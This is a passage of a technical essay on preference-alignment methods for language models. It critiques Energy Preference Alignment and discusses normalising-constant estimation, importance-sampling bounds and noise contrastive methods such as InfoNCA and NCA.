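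Hong and colleagues make the sum finite with two assumptions, which they call mild. Assumption B.1 states that only finitely many responses have any chance of being preferred to all others. Assumption B.2 states that the reward tends to minus infinity for every response outside this set and is below plus infinity for those inside it. The set can be very large, and Hong and colleagues note that other assumptions would also make the sum finite. But these two assume the enormous gap and make it infinite. They also conflict with the usual account of the Bradley-Terry model, in which random noise gives every response with a finite reward some chance of winning.

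The assumptions also mean that the policy can approach the optimum, π*, but never equal it. π* gives zero probability to any response with a reward of minus infinity, but a language model's softmax output gives every sequence a positive probability.

Another difficulty is that q doesn't exist at the start of training, when the policy is still the reference policy. Every log-ratio reward is then zero, so every term in the sum is one and the sum is infinite. Training would have to lower the log-ratio reward of gibberish by about 1,000. With β = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, that means lowering the log-probability of a 100-token string by more than 100,000, or about 1,000 per token. A language model's token log-probabilities normally vary far less than that.

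The slope-1 argument works for any finite set of responses. The difficulty arises because the sum, unlike Z(x), weights every token sequence equally.

### Uniqueness with finite data

Real datasets contain a few choices, not the full distribution p, so the IPM loss becomes the average of −log q over the chosen responses. Suppose annotators chose C three times, B twice and A never. The best-fitting q assigns 0.6 to C, 0.4 to B and 0 to A, so the log-ratio reward of A is minus infinity. With β = 1, the corresponding policy produces B two thirds of the time, C one third of the time and never A. This solution is unique, but it is wrong about A, and no finite rewards can produce it.

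Preference datasets usually have one preferred response per prompt, so the exact IPM estimate puts all the probability on that response. DPO has a similar problem with a single pair, since its loss, −log σ(d), keeps falling as the reward difference d grows. Both methods rely on early stopping and on the network's generalisation across prompts to avoid these extreme solutions. With finite data, the solution is unique only in this limiting sense, and uniqueness no longer guarantees the right policy.

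### Energy discrepancy

The infinite sum in q also has to be estimated. The classical way to train an energy-based model is to draw samples from it during training. *Energy-Based Modelling for Discrete and Mixed Data via Heat Equations* (2024) explains that long sampling runs take a lot of compute, while short ones bias the learned energies. Energy discrepancy avoids sampling from the model by making negative examples from the data.

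Take a preferred response y and change it at random to get z, for example by replacing some of its words. Someone who sees only z could use the model to guess which response it came from. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the correct guess is

p(z|y) exp(g(y)) / Σ_y′ p(z|y′) exp(g(y′))

The normalising constant of q would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The remaining sum covers only the responses that could have turned into z. Energy discrepancy is the average negative logarithm of this probability, leaving out a term that doesn't depend on g:

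E[ log Σ_y′ p(z|y′) exp(g(y′) − g(y)) ]

The true rewards minimise it because they give the correct probabilities for the guess. Hong and colleagues add that this minimiser is unique, up to a constant for each prompt, as long as z leaves some doubt about y. That condition is too weak. Suppose the responses fall into two groups and z reveals only the group. There is still doubt about y, but each sum covers a single group, so adding five to every reward in one group leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the minimiser to be unique, the random changes have to link all the responses, much as comparisons do under Ford's condition.

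In practice, one draws M negatives for each preferred response and computes

log(1 + Σ_j exp(g(y_j) − g(y))) − log M

Hong and colleagues prove that the average of this quantity converges to the energy discrepancy as the numbers of preferred responses and negatives grow. The proof requires negatives to be made symmetrically, meaning that turning y into z is as likely as turning z into y.

Hong and colleagues adapted their framework from *Training Discrete Energy-Based Models with Energy Discrepancy* (2023), which left text to future work. That paper also reports that the method struggles when the data fill only a small part of the space, as sensible text does. Training improves a lot if the model includes a base distribution that describes where the data lie. The reference policy could serve as this base distribution, but the IPM's sum leaves it out.

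### The EPA loss

Energy Preference Alignment (EPA) is Hong and colleagues' practical version. For each prompt, the loss is

−log { exp(g(y_w)) / [exp(g(y_w)) + Σ_strong exp(g(y)) + Σ_weak exp(g(y))] }

The strong negatives are the rejected responses to the same prompt. The weak negatives are responses to other prompts in the same training batch, treated as answers to this one. The weak negatives need no extra labels, because a response to one prompt rarely answers another. Short replies and refusals are exceptions, since they can suit many prompts.

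Without weak negatives, this is the DPO loss if there is one strong negative, and the "best of n" multinomial logit loss from the ranking experiments if there are several. EPA therefore extends the list the annotator saw with answers to other prompts and assumes the preferred response would have beaten them.

Hong and colleagues choose the two kinds of negatives by a rule of thumb from work on energy discrepancy. Negatives should be informative about the preferred response, as rejected ones are, and also vary widely, as mismatched ones do. Neither kind comes from the symmetric process that the convergence proof requires. They point out that this requirement is sufficient and may not be necessary, but EPA still has no convergence proof. They promised in the preprint's abstract that the approximation error would vanish with enough negatives, but dropped this promise from the abstract of the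 conference version.

In each training step, a negative's share of the denominator sets how hard the loss pushes it down and the preferred response up. The shares start equal because every log-ratio reward is zero. DPO's one negative starts with a share of 1/2. With one strong and two weak negatives, their combined share is 3/4, so the preferred response gets a stronger push. With β = 0.01, a weak negative's log-probability has to fall by 100 relative to the other responses for its weight to shrink by a factor of about 2.7. Weak negatives can therefore influence training for a long time.

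### Best of four and best of all

The theory also requires the preferred responses to be drawn from p, the distribution of the best response among all. But in UltraFeedback, each preferred response is only the best of four. Hong and colleagues call this an arguably close approximation, since only finitely many responses could be better and infinitely many are worse.

It is a poor approximation if the four responses come from a policy with preferences of its own. Suppose that the reference policy in the example writes all four, repeats included, and an annotator picks the best according to Plackett-Luce:

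| Response | IPM probability | Chosen as best of four | Chosen as best of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.090 | 0.380 | 0.279 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.396 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.665 | 0.224 | 0.343 |

The annotator chooses C less often than A because C is often missing from the list. As the lists get very long, the choice probabilities approach π* with β = 1, not the IPM, because each response appears in proportion to its reference probability. An exact IPM fit to the best-of-four choices would give C a reward 0.53 below A's instead of two above it.

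The strong negatives largely protect EPA from this error. If the strong negatives are all the other responses on the annotator's list, the loss without weak negatives is the Plackett-Luce probability of the first pick, which recovers the right reward differences whichever policy generated the list. Adding weak negatives distorts these differences only slightly if the weak negatives would always lose.

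### Results on Mistral-7B

Hong and colleagues started with a version of Mistral-7B that could already follow instructions. For each UltraFeedback prompt, one training dataset had a preferred and a rejected response, and the other had all four responses. They used a β of 0.01 for every method in the main comparison, tried three learning rates for each, and kept whichever of three saved models had the best MT-Bench score. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are percentages.

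| Data | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 8.16 | 5.47 | 6.44 |
| Pairs | DPO | 17.43 | 15.24 | 7.55 |
| Pairs | IPO | 12.97 | 10.13 | 7.31 |
| Pairs | KTO | 12.62 | 11.29 | 7.21 |
| Pairs | NCA | 14.64 | 11.27 | 7.39 |
| Pairs | EPA | 19.20 | 19.26 | 7.71 |
| Four responses | Plackett-Luce DPO | 15.95 | 14.68 | 7.57 |
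| Four responses | NCA | 15.08 | 11.85 | 7.28 |
| Four responses | InfoNCA | 17.30 | 16.25 | 7.50 |
| Four responses | EPA | 22.03 | 21.44 | 7.58 |

IPO trains the difference between two log-ratio rewards towards a fixed number, and KTO models good and bad responses separately. NCA and InfoNCA are noise contrastive methods, which learn by distinguishing good samples from others.

EPA has the best score in every column for both datasets. On pairs, it beats DPO by 4.0 points on the raw AlpacaEval score but by only 1.8 on the length-controlled one. With 805 questions, the standard error of each win rate is about 1.3 points if each answer is scored as a win or a loss, so a lead of 1.8 is not decisive. Each result in the table comes from a single training run, and GPT-4 models both labelled the training data and judged the two benchmarks.

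A further experiment used seven values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, with two runs per setting. It measured how far each policy had moved from the reference policy and how highly GPT-4 rated its answers to 80 MT-Bench prompts. EPA generally scored higher than DPO among policies that had moved far, but the two were indistinguishable among those that had stayed close. DPO's scores fell quickly after the first pass through the data, whereas EPA's peaked at the end of the second pass and then fell more slowly.

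### How many negatives, and at what cost

In the next table, the number of negatives per preferred response varies by row. The first row is DPO, and Hong and colleagues say that the row with three strong negatives and no weak ones corresponds to InfoNCA.

| Strong | Weak | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 17.43 | 15.24 | 7.55 |
| 0 | 2 | 9.37 | 6.74 | 6.57 |
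| 1 | 1 | 21.14 | 20.55 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.20 | 19.26 | 7.71 |
| 1 | 6 | 16.63 | 15.78 | 7.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 17.30 | 16.25 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 22.03 | 21.44 | 7.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 21.31 | 20.13 | 7.58 |
| 3 | 6 | 24.01 | 23.44 | 7.35 |
| 3 | 8 | 24.54 | 23.75 | 7.19 |
| 3 | 10 | 23.58 | 22.78 | 7.43 |

Training on weak negatives alone barely improves the starting model, because its answers already address the question. Adding one or two weak negatives to strong ones improves results on AlpacaEval.

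The theory predicts that more negatives should give a better approximation. But with one strong negative, both AlpacaEval scores fall as the number of weak negatives rises from one to six. With three strong negatives, eight weak ones give the best AlpacaEval scores but the worst MT-Bench score, well below DPO's. On pairs, one weak negative gives better AlpacaEval scores than two, but a lower MT-Bench score. The main result for pairs uses two.

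Extra negatives require more computation and memory, and Hong and colleagues call EPA's inefficiency in both a major handicap. DPO processes two responses per prompt, while EPA processes four with one strong and two weak negatives, and twelve with three strong and eight weak ones. The policy has to score each mismatched response again as an answer to the new prompt, and training has to keep the intermediate results in memory to compute the gradient.

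### Simpler changes to DPO

Two experiments suggest that much of EPA's gain doesn't depend on the IPM. In one, Hong and colleagues gave DPO the weak negatives as additional rejected responses in ordinary pairs. In the other, they added a constant margin to the log-ratio reward of the rejected response, so that the preferred response's reward has to exceed it by more. They also tried the margin with EPA. The EPA rows here use one strong and two weak negatives.

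| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.43 | 15.24 | 7.55 |
| DPO with one weak pair per prompt | 18.99 | 17.00 | 7.37 |
| DPO with two weak pairs per prompt | 18.49 | 18.72 | 7.42 |
| DPO with a margin | 22.33 | 20.61 | 7.67 |
| EPA | 19.20 | 19.26 | 7.71 |
| EPA with a margin | 23.00 | 22.47 | 7.68 |

EPA leads DPO by 4.0 points on the raw AlpacaEval score. Adding two weak pairs to DPO's training data recovers 3.5 of those points but lowers its MT-Bench score. Hong and colleagues see no obvious theoretical link between these pairs and a better Bradley-Terry estimate. But the pairs compare the preferred response with responses missing from the original data, which is the gap their own example shows.

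DPO with a margin beats plain EPA by 3.1 points on the length-controlled score and 1.4 on the raw score, and trails it by 0.04 on MT-Bench. It uses no weak negatives and still processes two responses per prompt. Hong and colleagues interpret the margin as a rough substitute for more strong negatives, since a margin of 1.4 multiplies the rejected response's weight by about four. The margin also raises the initial push on the preferred response from 0.5 to 0.8, close to EPA's 0.75. A stronger push may explain part of EPA's gain, although the search over learning rates should have reduced this effect. Hong and colleagues also took the best settings from earlier work for the methods with added tricks, instead of fixing β.

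When both methods use a margin, EPA leads DPO by 0.7 points on the length-controlled score, 1.9 on the raw score and 0.01 on MT-Bench. Hong and colleagues also found similar gains for both methods from giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. With this weighting, DPO reached 21.90 and 21.04 on AlpacaEval, and EPA reached 22.80 and 22.26.

### Measuring the slope

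Hong and colleagues also tested directly whether EPA comes closer to slope-1 linearity, using 500 held-out UltraFeedback prompts with four responses each and GPT-4's ratings as the true rewards. The average within-prompt correlation between ratings and log-ratio rewards was 0.47 for DPO and 0.58 for EPA with one strong and two weak negatives. They then fitted a line with a slope of exactly one to each prompt's four responses and summed the squared errors. The sum averaged 5.78 for DPO, 5.26 for the same EPA variant and 5.01 for EPA with three strong negatives, which correspond to typical errors of 1.20, 1.15 and 1.12 rating points per response.

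The higher correlation is more convincing than the slope. A slope of one has a clear meaning only if one rating point equals one unit of Bradley-Terry reward, and nothing in the ratings ensures that. The test also covers only real answers to the prompt, but the argument against DPO concerns responses outside the data.

EPA did worse than DPO on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The starting model solved 42.1 per cent of the problems, the DPO model 46.3 per cent and the EPA model 41.9 per cent. The difference between DPO and EPA is a little over twice its standard error. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Winograd, a test of common sense, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that EPA may weaken the model's other abilities more than DPO does, but consider these three tests too few to settle the question.

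## How many samples a normalising constant needs

Unlike the IPM's sum, the policy's normalising constant Z(x) is an average over the reference policy's own responses:

Z(x) = E_{π_ref}[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

To estimate Z(x), a developer can sample n responses from the reference policy, score them with a reward model and average the weights exp(r/β). This is a form of importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to learn about another. A response's weight divided by Z(x) equals π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the optimal policy's probability of producing that response relative to the reference policy's.

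The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals Z(x) on average. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) points out that Z(x) depends only on the distribution of rewards among the reference policy's responses, so the number of possible responses doesn't matter in itself. Rare responses with high rewards make Z(x) difficult to estimate.

### A rare good response

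Suppose one in every 1,000 responses from the reference policy has a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and β = 0.1. A response with a reward of 1 has a weight of e^10, or about 22,026, and any other response has a weight of 1. Z is therefore 0.999 + 22.026, or about 23.

A sample of 100 responses contains no good response 90 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then exactly 1. If the sample contains one good response, the estimate is 221, so a sample of this size can't give an estimate close to 23.

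The error also can't be detected from the sample's variance. When all 100 weights are equal, their variance is zero, so the estimate looks perfectly precise. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that this flaw is general. A developer who stops sampling once the estimated variance falls below some tolerance will, with high probability, stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is.

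Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs. A small average, such as 1 per cent, indicates that the sample is large enough. In the example, the share averages about 10 per cent for runs of 100, which correctly indicates that the sample is too small. But the share is exactly 1 per cent in nine runs out of ten, and only the runs that happen to include a good response show the problem. They also construct a case where the test fails because one extremely rare outcome holds half of the target's probability.

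### Normally distributed rewards

Reward models give a range of scores, so a more realistic example has normally distributed rewards. Let their mean under the reference policy be 0 and their standard deviation 1. For such a reward, the average of exp(t r) is exp(t²/2). The average weight is therefore exp(1/(2β²)), and the average squared weight is exp(2/β²). The relative variance of one sample is the variance of its weight divided by the square of the average weight:

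exp(2/β²) / exp(1/β²) − 1 = exp(1/β²) − 1

Averaging n samples divides this by n, and the square root of the result is the typical relative error. A different mean reward would multiply every weight by the same factor, so the relative error would not change. If the rewards had standard deviation σ, the exponent would be σ²/β².

| β | Samples for a 100% error | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
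| 1 | 2 | 172 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 5,360 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 7.2 × 10^12 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 2.7 × 10^45 |

Matrenok and colleagues use the same formula but give a figure of roughly 10^40 for β = 0.1. The figures differ only because they round e^100, which is 2.7 × 10^43.

The formula for the noise in β log Z(x), the quantity that appears in a training loss, holds only when the number of samples n is much larger than exp(1/β²), which is about 10^43 at β = 0.1. With fewer samples, the main problem is that the estimate is too low. At β = 0.1, the true value of β log Z is 5, but the best of 1,000 responses typically has a reward of about 3.2, and the estimate is about 2.6. Dividing the gap of 2.4 by β gives an error of 24 in log-probability. A loss that used this estimate would train the policy towards probabilities that add up to e^24 instead of 1.

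The shape of the reward distribution matters as much as β. If rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the relative variance at β = 0.1 would be 4, and 400 samples would give a 10 per cent error. Normal rewards with the same standard deviation would need about 400,000 samples for the same error, because a few rewards lie far above the rest. Matrenok and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing each reward with its quantile among the reference policy's responses, so the constant is known exactly.

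### Variance and KL divergence

Estimates based on the variance can greatly exceed the number of samples needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that about exp(KL(π* ‖ π_ref)) samples are necessary and sufficient, provided that the log of the ratio π*/π_ref stays close to its mean when responses are sampled from π*.

With normal rewards, the optimal policy shifts the mean reward from 0 to 1/β and keeps the standard deviation at 1. The KL divergence is then 1/(2β²), which is 50 at β = 0.1, and exp(50) is about 5 × 10^21. That is still too many samples to draw, but far fewer than 10^43.

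The two figures differ because they depend on different responses. The variance comes mostly from responses with rewards near 20, which even 10^43 samples would almost certainly not include. Z comes mostly from responses with rewards near 10, and the reference policy produces a response with a reward above 10 about once in 10^23 samples. That number of samples is somewhat above exp(50), but the theorem fixes the exponent only to within a few standard deviations of the log-ratio, and the standard deviation here is 10.

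In the one-in-1,000 example, the two approaches give similar sample sizes. The KL divergence of 6.43 gives 620 samples, and the variance gives 914 for a 100 per cent error.

### Bounds for any distribution of rewards

Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, drop the condition on the log-ratio. Their bounds apply to any pair of distributions in which the first can produce everything that the second can. Write ρ(y) for the ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). They define the coverage at a level M, and the integrated coverage up to that level, as

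Cov_M = the probability that ρ(y) ≥ M when π* writes y

ICov_M = ∫₀^M Cov_t dt

Despite the name, high coverage at a large M is undesirable, because it means the optimal policy often generates responses that the reference policy hardly ever generates.

If M is large enough that ICov_M/M is at most ε/4, a developer needs at most a constant times M log(1/δ)/ε samples to estimate Z to within a fraction ε of its value, with a failure probability of at most δ. The estimator that achieves this splits the samples into groups, averages the weights in each group and takes the median of the averages, so an extreme weight in one group can't spoil the result.

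The lower bound has the same form. For any ε up to 1/2, Block and Shetty construct targets for which every estimator needs at least M/ε samples to succeed with probability 2/3, where M now satisfies ICov_M/M ≤ ε. They assume that no single outcome has positive probability under the reference distribution. Language models don't strictly meet this condition, but most long responses have a tiny probability.

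In the one-in-1,000 example, ρ is 957 for good responses and 0.043 for the others. Once M exceeds 957, the integrated coverage stays at 915, which is one plus the relative variance. Ignoring constant factors, M must be 9,150 for a 10 per cent error, so the developer needs about 91,500 samples. The variance formula gives nearly the same number. Unlike that formula, integrated coverage gives a finite answer even when the variance is infinite.

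If a developer knows only the KL divergence, the number of samples that suffices is of the order of

exp(c KL(π* ‖ π_ref)/ε)/ε

for some constant c, and in the worst case no estimator can avoid this exponential growth. The KL divergence is now divided by ε, which makes the bound much larger than exp(KL).

Z is hard to estimate when a rare group of responses accounts for a fraction ε of it. Suppose the reference policy generates a response from this group with probability p. For all other responses, ρ is 1 − ε, so until a response from the group is sampled, every weight is the same and the estimate is too low by a fraction ε. Sampling one takes about 1/p draws. The KL divergence is roughly ε log(ε/p), so 1/p is roughly exp(KL/ε)/ε. With ε = 0.1 and a KL divergence of 1, that is about 220,000 samples, whereas exp(KL) is less than 3. This is consistent with the exp(KL) rule, whose condition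 fails here because log ρ takes two very different values.

### Drawing a sample takes less

A developer may need only a response from the optimal policy π*, not the value of Z. Block and Shetty prove that drawing such a response is easier than estimating Z. On the order of M log(1/ε) reference samples are enough to draw a response from a distribution within total variation distance ε of π*, where M is a level at which the coverage has fallen to about ε.

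In the example, M is just above 957. With ε = 0.1, this gives about 2,200 samples, compared with 91,500 for estimating the constant. A simple method is to draw 2,200 responses and choose one with probability proportional to its weight. The chosen response is good about 84 per cent of the time, against 96 per cent for a response drawn from π* itself. The sample only needs to contain a good response for this purpose. Estimating Z accurately also requires knowing how common good responses are, which takes many of them.

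### What the bounds do not rule out

The lower bounds describe hard cases, and many prompts may be easier. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) estimated Z from reference samples to calculate how much reward the optimal policy would gain at each KL divergence. They used a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model to answer harmful prompts safely. With penalties from 0.05 to 5, the estimated gain usually stabilised after fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though it needed more samples when the penalty was small.

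A stable estimate is encouraging but may still be wrong. Their estimate of the KL divergence can never exceed log n, because it compares a distribution over the n sampled responses with one that gives each of them probability 1/n. The limit is 6.9 for 1,000 samples and 9.2 for the 10,000 they used for their final curves. If the true divergence on some prompt were 50, the estimate from 10,000 samples would still be at most 9.2. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the same responses, so they can't account for responses that were never sampled.

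The bounds also assume that all samples come from the reference policy. Sampling from a better distribution q can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, as long as the weights correct for the change. Each weight becomes π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β)/q(y|x). Suppose that, in the one-in-1,000 example, good responses make up half of the samples from q, and q keeps the reference policy's proportions within the good responses and within the rest. Reaching a 10 per cent error then takes 83 samples instead of 91,400.

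Researchers who simulate rare physical events rely on this method. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) shift the sampling distribution towards the most likely way for an event to happen, then adjust it to the local shape of the problem. In one test, they estimated a probability of 5 × 10^−203 from 100,000 simulated paths. They also warn that a badly chosen sampling distribution can do worse than plain sampling. Their version needs gradients, a smooth boundary around the event and a single most likely path. It can't be applied directly to text, which is discrete and allows many different good answers.

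Bridge sampling also uses samples from the target distribution, combining them with samples from another source to estimate Z. Noise contrastive estimation trains a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart. When the rest of the model is fixed, it gives the same estimate of Z as the optimal form of bridge sampling, as Martino (2026) explains in *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling*.

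Finally, Block and Shetty's estimators use only the weights. They don't use the text of the prompt, though a network might be able to use it to predict Z(x) from similar prompts. They also don't use any special structure in the rewards. For example, if a response can only pass or fail, Z(x) depends on a single unknown number, the pass rate.

### The gradient of log Z

Training by gradient descent requires the gradient of log Z, which is easier to obtain than Z. Let r_θ be a reward function with trainable parameters θ, and let p_θ be the energy-based model π_ref(y|x) exp(r_θ(x, y)/β)/Z_θ(x). Differentiating the logarithm of the sum gives

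∇ log Z_θ(x) = ∇Z_θ(x)/Z_θ(x) = Σ_y [π_ref(y|x) exp(r_θ(x, y)/β)/Z_θ(x)] ∇r_θ(x, y)/β

The expression in square brackets is p_θ(y|x), so

∇ log Z_θ(x) = (1/β) E_{p_θ}[∇r_θ(x, y)]

The gradient is therefore an average under the model. In the example with three responses and β = 1, raising C's reward by 0.01 raises log Z by about 0.0034, because π* gives C a probability of 0.343.

For maximum likelihood training on a preferred response y_w, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

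∇ log p_θ(y_w|x) = (1/β) (∇r_θ(x, y_w) − E_{p_θ}[∇r_θ(x, y)])

Each step raises the reward of the preferred response and lowers the rewards of responses that the model would produce. Even one sample from p_θ gives an unbiased estimate of the second term, and the estimate does not involve Z.

That sample is hard to get because a reward network can score responses but can't generate them. Reweighting samples from the reference model brings back the original problem, since 100 of them would usually miss the good response. The alternative is to start with some text and make a long series of small random changes to it. Contrastive divergence stops this process early, which biases the gradient.

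A similar identity holds for the strength of the penalty. Let s = 1/β, and let π_s be the optimal policy at that strength. The derivative of log Z with respect to s is the average reward under π_s. Since log Z is 0 when s = 0, integrating the average reward from s = 0 to s = 1/β gives log Z. With standard normal rewards, the average reward under π_s is s, and integrating from 0 to 10 gives 50, the correct value of log Z for β = 0.1.

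Simulated annealing uses these intermediate policies to estimate Z in stages, as the product of many modest ratios. With normally distributed rewards, a developer could go from s = 0 to s = 10 in ten steps of one. Each ratio has a relative variance of e − 1, or about 1.72, per sample, so a 10 per cent error would take about 17,000 samples in total, compared with 10^45 from the reference policy alone. In *Optimal Simulated Annealing for Partition Function Estimation*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that a schedule fixed in advance needs on the order of q log(h)/ε² samples, where q is an upper bound on the log of the ratio between the last constant and the first, and h is an upper bound on the average score at the last stage. The number of samples therefore grows roughly in proportion to log Z instead of Z. The theorem applies to finite sets of outcomes whose scores are either zero or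 at least one.

However, every stage needs samples from its own π_s. For a language model, each π_s is the optimal policy for some value of β, and training is meant to find such a policy.

### A constant over a single score

Energy-based models of rewards face a much smaller sum. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, add a small network f to a finished reward model. The original model gives each response one score. The new network takes the embedding e that the reward model has computed from the prompt and response, and rates how plausible each possible score r is:

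p(r|e) = exp(f(e, r))/Z(e), where Z(e) = ∫ exp(f(e, r)) dr

This integral is over a single variable, so a few hundred evenly spaced scores should approximate it well. The network also takes little compute to run because it is less than 3 per cent of the reward model's size.

Even so, Lochab and Zhang report that maximum likelihood training with an approximate constant was unstable or performed poorly in early experiments. They switched to a form of noise contrastive estimation, in which f is trained to identify a slightly perturbed copy of the original score in a list of random scores near it. Z(e) appears in every term, so it cancels. They took the scores from the original reward model, after removing the roughly 25 per cent of pairs on which it disagreed with the human label. At test time, their method adjusts each score step by step towards the most plausible value.

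On RMB, a benchmark for reward models, accuracy on pairs rose from 52.1 to 58.1 per cent for harmlessness and from 48.6 to 53.0 per cent for helpfulness. The gains were smaller, 2.6 and 0.3 points, when the models chose among several responses. Three ways of combining several reward models all scored below the original model on average. The adjusted scores can replace the original rewards in the penalised objective, but the policy's normalising constant is still a sum over every possible response.

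## Rejected responses as samples of the constant: noise contrastive methods and MC-PO

Noise contrastive estimation (NCE) fits an unnormalised model by training it to tell real data from noise. When NCE is applied to preference data, the rejected responses are the samples used to estimate the normalising constant. In this view, DPO estimates the constant from a single rejected response.

### Telling data from noise

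Suppose a developer mixes samples from an unknown distribution p with equally many noise samples from a known distribution q. The probability that a sample y came from p is p(y)/(p(y) + q(y)), which equals σ(log p(y) − log q(y)). Binary NCE replaces log p(y) with a model's score minus c, an estimate of the log normalizing constant, and trains the model and c together to classify the samples. Maximum likelihood can't learn c this way, because lowering c would raise the likelihood of every sample without limit. In NCE, if c is too low, the classifier mistakes noise for samples from p, so training raises c.

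With language models, every prompt has its own constant. Singh, Tu and Sindhwani (2023), in *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies*, where they train energy-based models to choose robot actions, explain that binary NCE then works only if the model can produce scores whose constant is one for every prompt. Ranking NCE doesn't need this. It hides one real sample y₀ among M noise samples and trains the model to find it. By Bayes' rule, sample i is the real one with probability

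w(y_i) / Σ_j w(y_j), where w(y) = exp(s(y))/q(y)

and s is the model's score. The constant would appear in every term, so it cancels. Singh and colleagues prove that the correct scores are optimal whatever the noise distribution, if the model is flexible enough and the data are unlimited. With finite data, the noise matters. If it has the same distribution as the data, the estimates have 1 + 1/M times the variance of maximum likelihood estimates, so one noise sample doubles the variance and five add 20 per cent.

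### InfoNCA and NCA

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) treats the optimal policy π* as the source of real data and the reference policy π_ref as the source of noise. In the example with β = 1, suppose one of the responses C and A came from π* and the other from π_ref. Because π*/π_ref is proportional to exp(r), the probability that C came from π* is 0.881, which is also the probability that people prefer C to A.

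Their first method, InfoNCA, is a form of ranking NCE for responses with numerical scores. For K responses with scores r₁, …, r_K, the loss is

−Σ_i t_i log[exp(g(y_i)) / Σ_j exp(g(y_j))], where t_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

and g is again the log-ratio reward. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 and α = 1, the targets t_i are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. As α approaches zero, the best response gets the whole target, and the loss becomes the "best of n" multinomial logit loss, which for two responses is the DPO loss. At the optimum, g equals r/α plus a constant for each prompt. Since g already contains β, the strength of the penalty is the product αβ.

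Their other method, NCA, is a form of binary NCE. It looks at one response at a time and asks whether it came from π* or π_ref. The loss is

−Σ_i [t_i log σ(g(y_i)) + (1/K) log σ(−g(y_i))]

The first term raises each log-ratio reward and the second lowers it. At the start of training, the net effect on a response's reward is proportional to t_i − 1/K, so rewards rise for responses with above-average targets and fall for the rest.

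The constant does not cancel in NCA. The optimal reward is r/α − log Z(x), and the K scored responses are used to estimate Z(x). At this optimum, exp(g) must average one over the reference policy's responses. Every policy satisfies this when β = 1, because exp(g) is then π_θ/π_ref. When β is between 0 and 1, the average is below one for every policy except the reference policy, so no other policy can reach the theorem's optimum. InfoNCA avoids this problem because it allows any constant.

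### Relative and absolute likelihood

DPO and InfoNCA depend only on the differences between log-ratio rewards. The DPO loss is therefore 0.127 whether the preferred and rejected responses have rewards of 1 and −1 or −1 and −3, even though in the second case the policy produces the preferred response less often than the reference policy does. The NCA loss for two responses, with α close to zero, rises from 1.13 in the first case to 1.49 in the second. NCA also sets a finite target for the preferred response, g = log 2, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap between a single pair.

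Chen, He and colleagues observed that the likelihood of preferred responses fell during DPO training and rose during NCA training. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) attribute the fall to the dominant influence of rejected responses on the DPO loss, and propose a version of DPO that bounds this influence. But a preferred response should sometimes become less likely. In the example, the probability of A falls from 0.6 to 0.279 under π*, so A should become less likely even when it was preferred to a worse response.

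Chen, He and colleagues trained two models on preference pairs from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. The table gives the models' average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning.

| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5% | 25.5% | 35.7% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3% | 50.1% | 57.9% |

Nearly all of NCA's 10-point lead over DPO on the smaller model comes from three sets of math word problems. Unlike the larger model, the smaller one had not already learned to imitate the preferred answers in UltraInteract. Some of its gain may therefore come from imitation, which NCA encourages by raising the likelihood of those answers.

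The difference was smaller for general instructions. On UltraFeedback, which has four scored responses per prompt, InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench and NCA scored 7.52, against 7.34 for DPO on pairs. Training DPO on all six pairs of the four responses gave 7.38, so the extra responses helped more in the InfoNCA loss than as additional DPO pairs.

More recent results from speech synthesis support the likelihood pattern but do not show a simple link between likelihood and quality. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained a speech model to prefer human recordings to its own output. With β = 0.1, DPO lowered the log-likelihood of the recordings by 0.348 per token and NCA raised it by 0.033. A speech recogniser got 3.87 per cent of words wrong before training, 4.59 per cent after DPO and between 3.67 and 3.77 per cent after NCA. In other settings,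 intelligibility fell while the likelihood of the recordings rose, or improved while the likelihood fell.

### Preference training as maximum likelihood

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, use choices instead of scores. They start from the model

p_θ(y|x) = q(y|x) exp(g(y)) / Z_θ(x), where Z_θ(x) = Σ_y q(y|x) exp(g(y))

and q is a proposal distribution, one that the developer can sample from. They assume that the preferred response y₀ is a sample from π* and fit p_θ by maximum likelihood. Leaving out log q, which training cannot change, the loss is

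−g(y₀) + log Z_θ(x)

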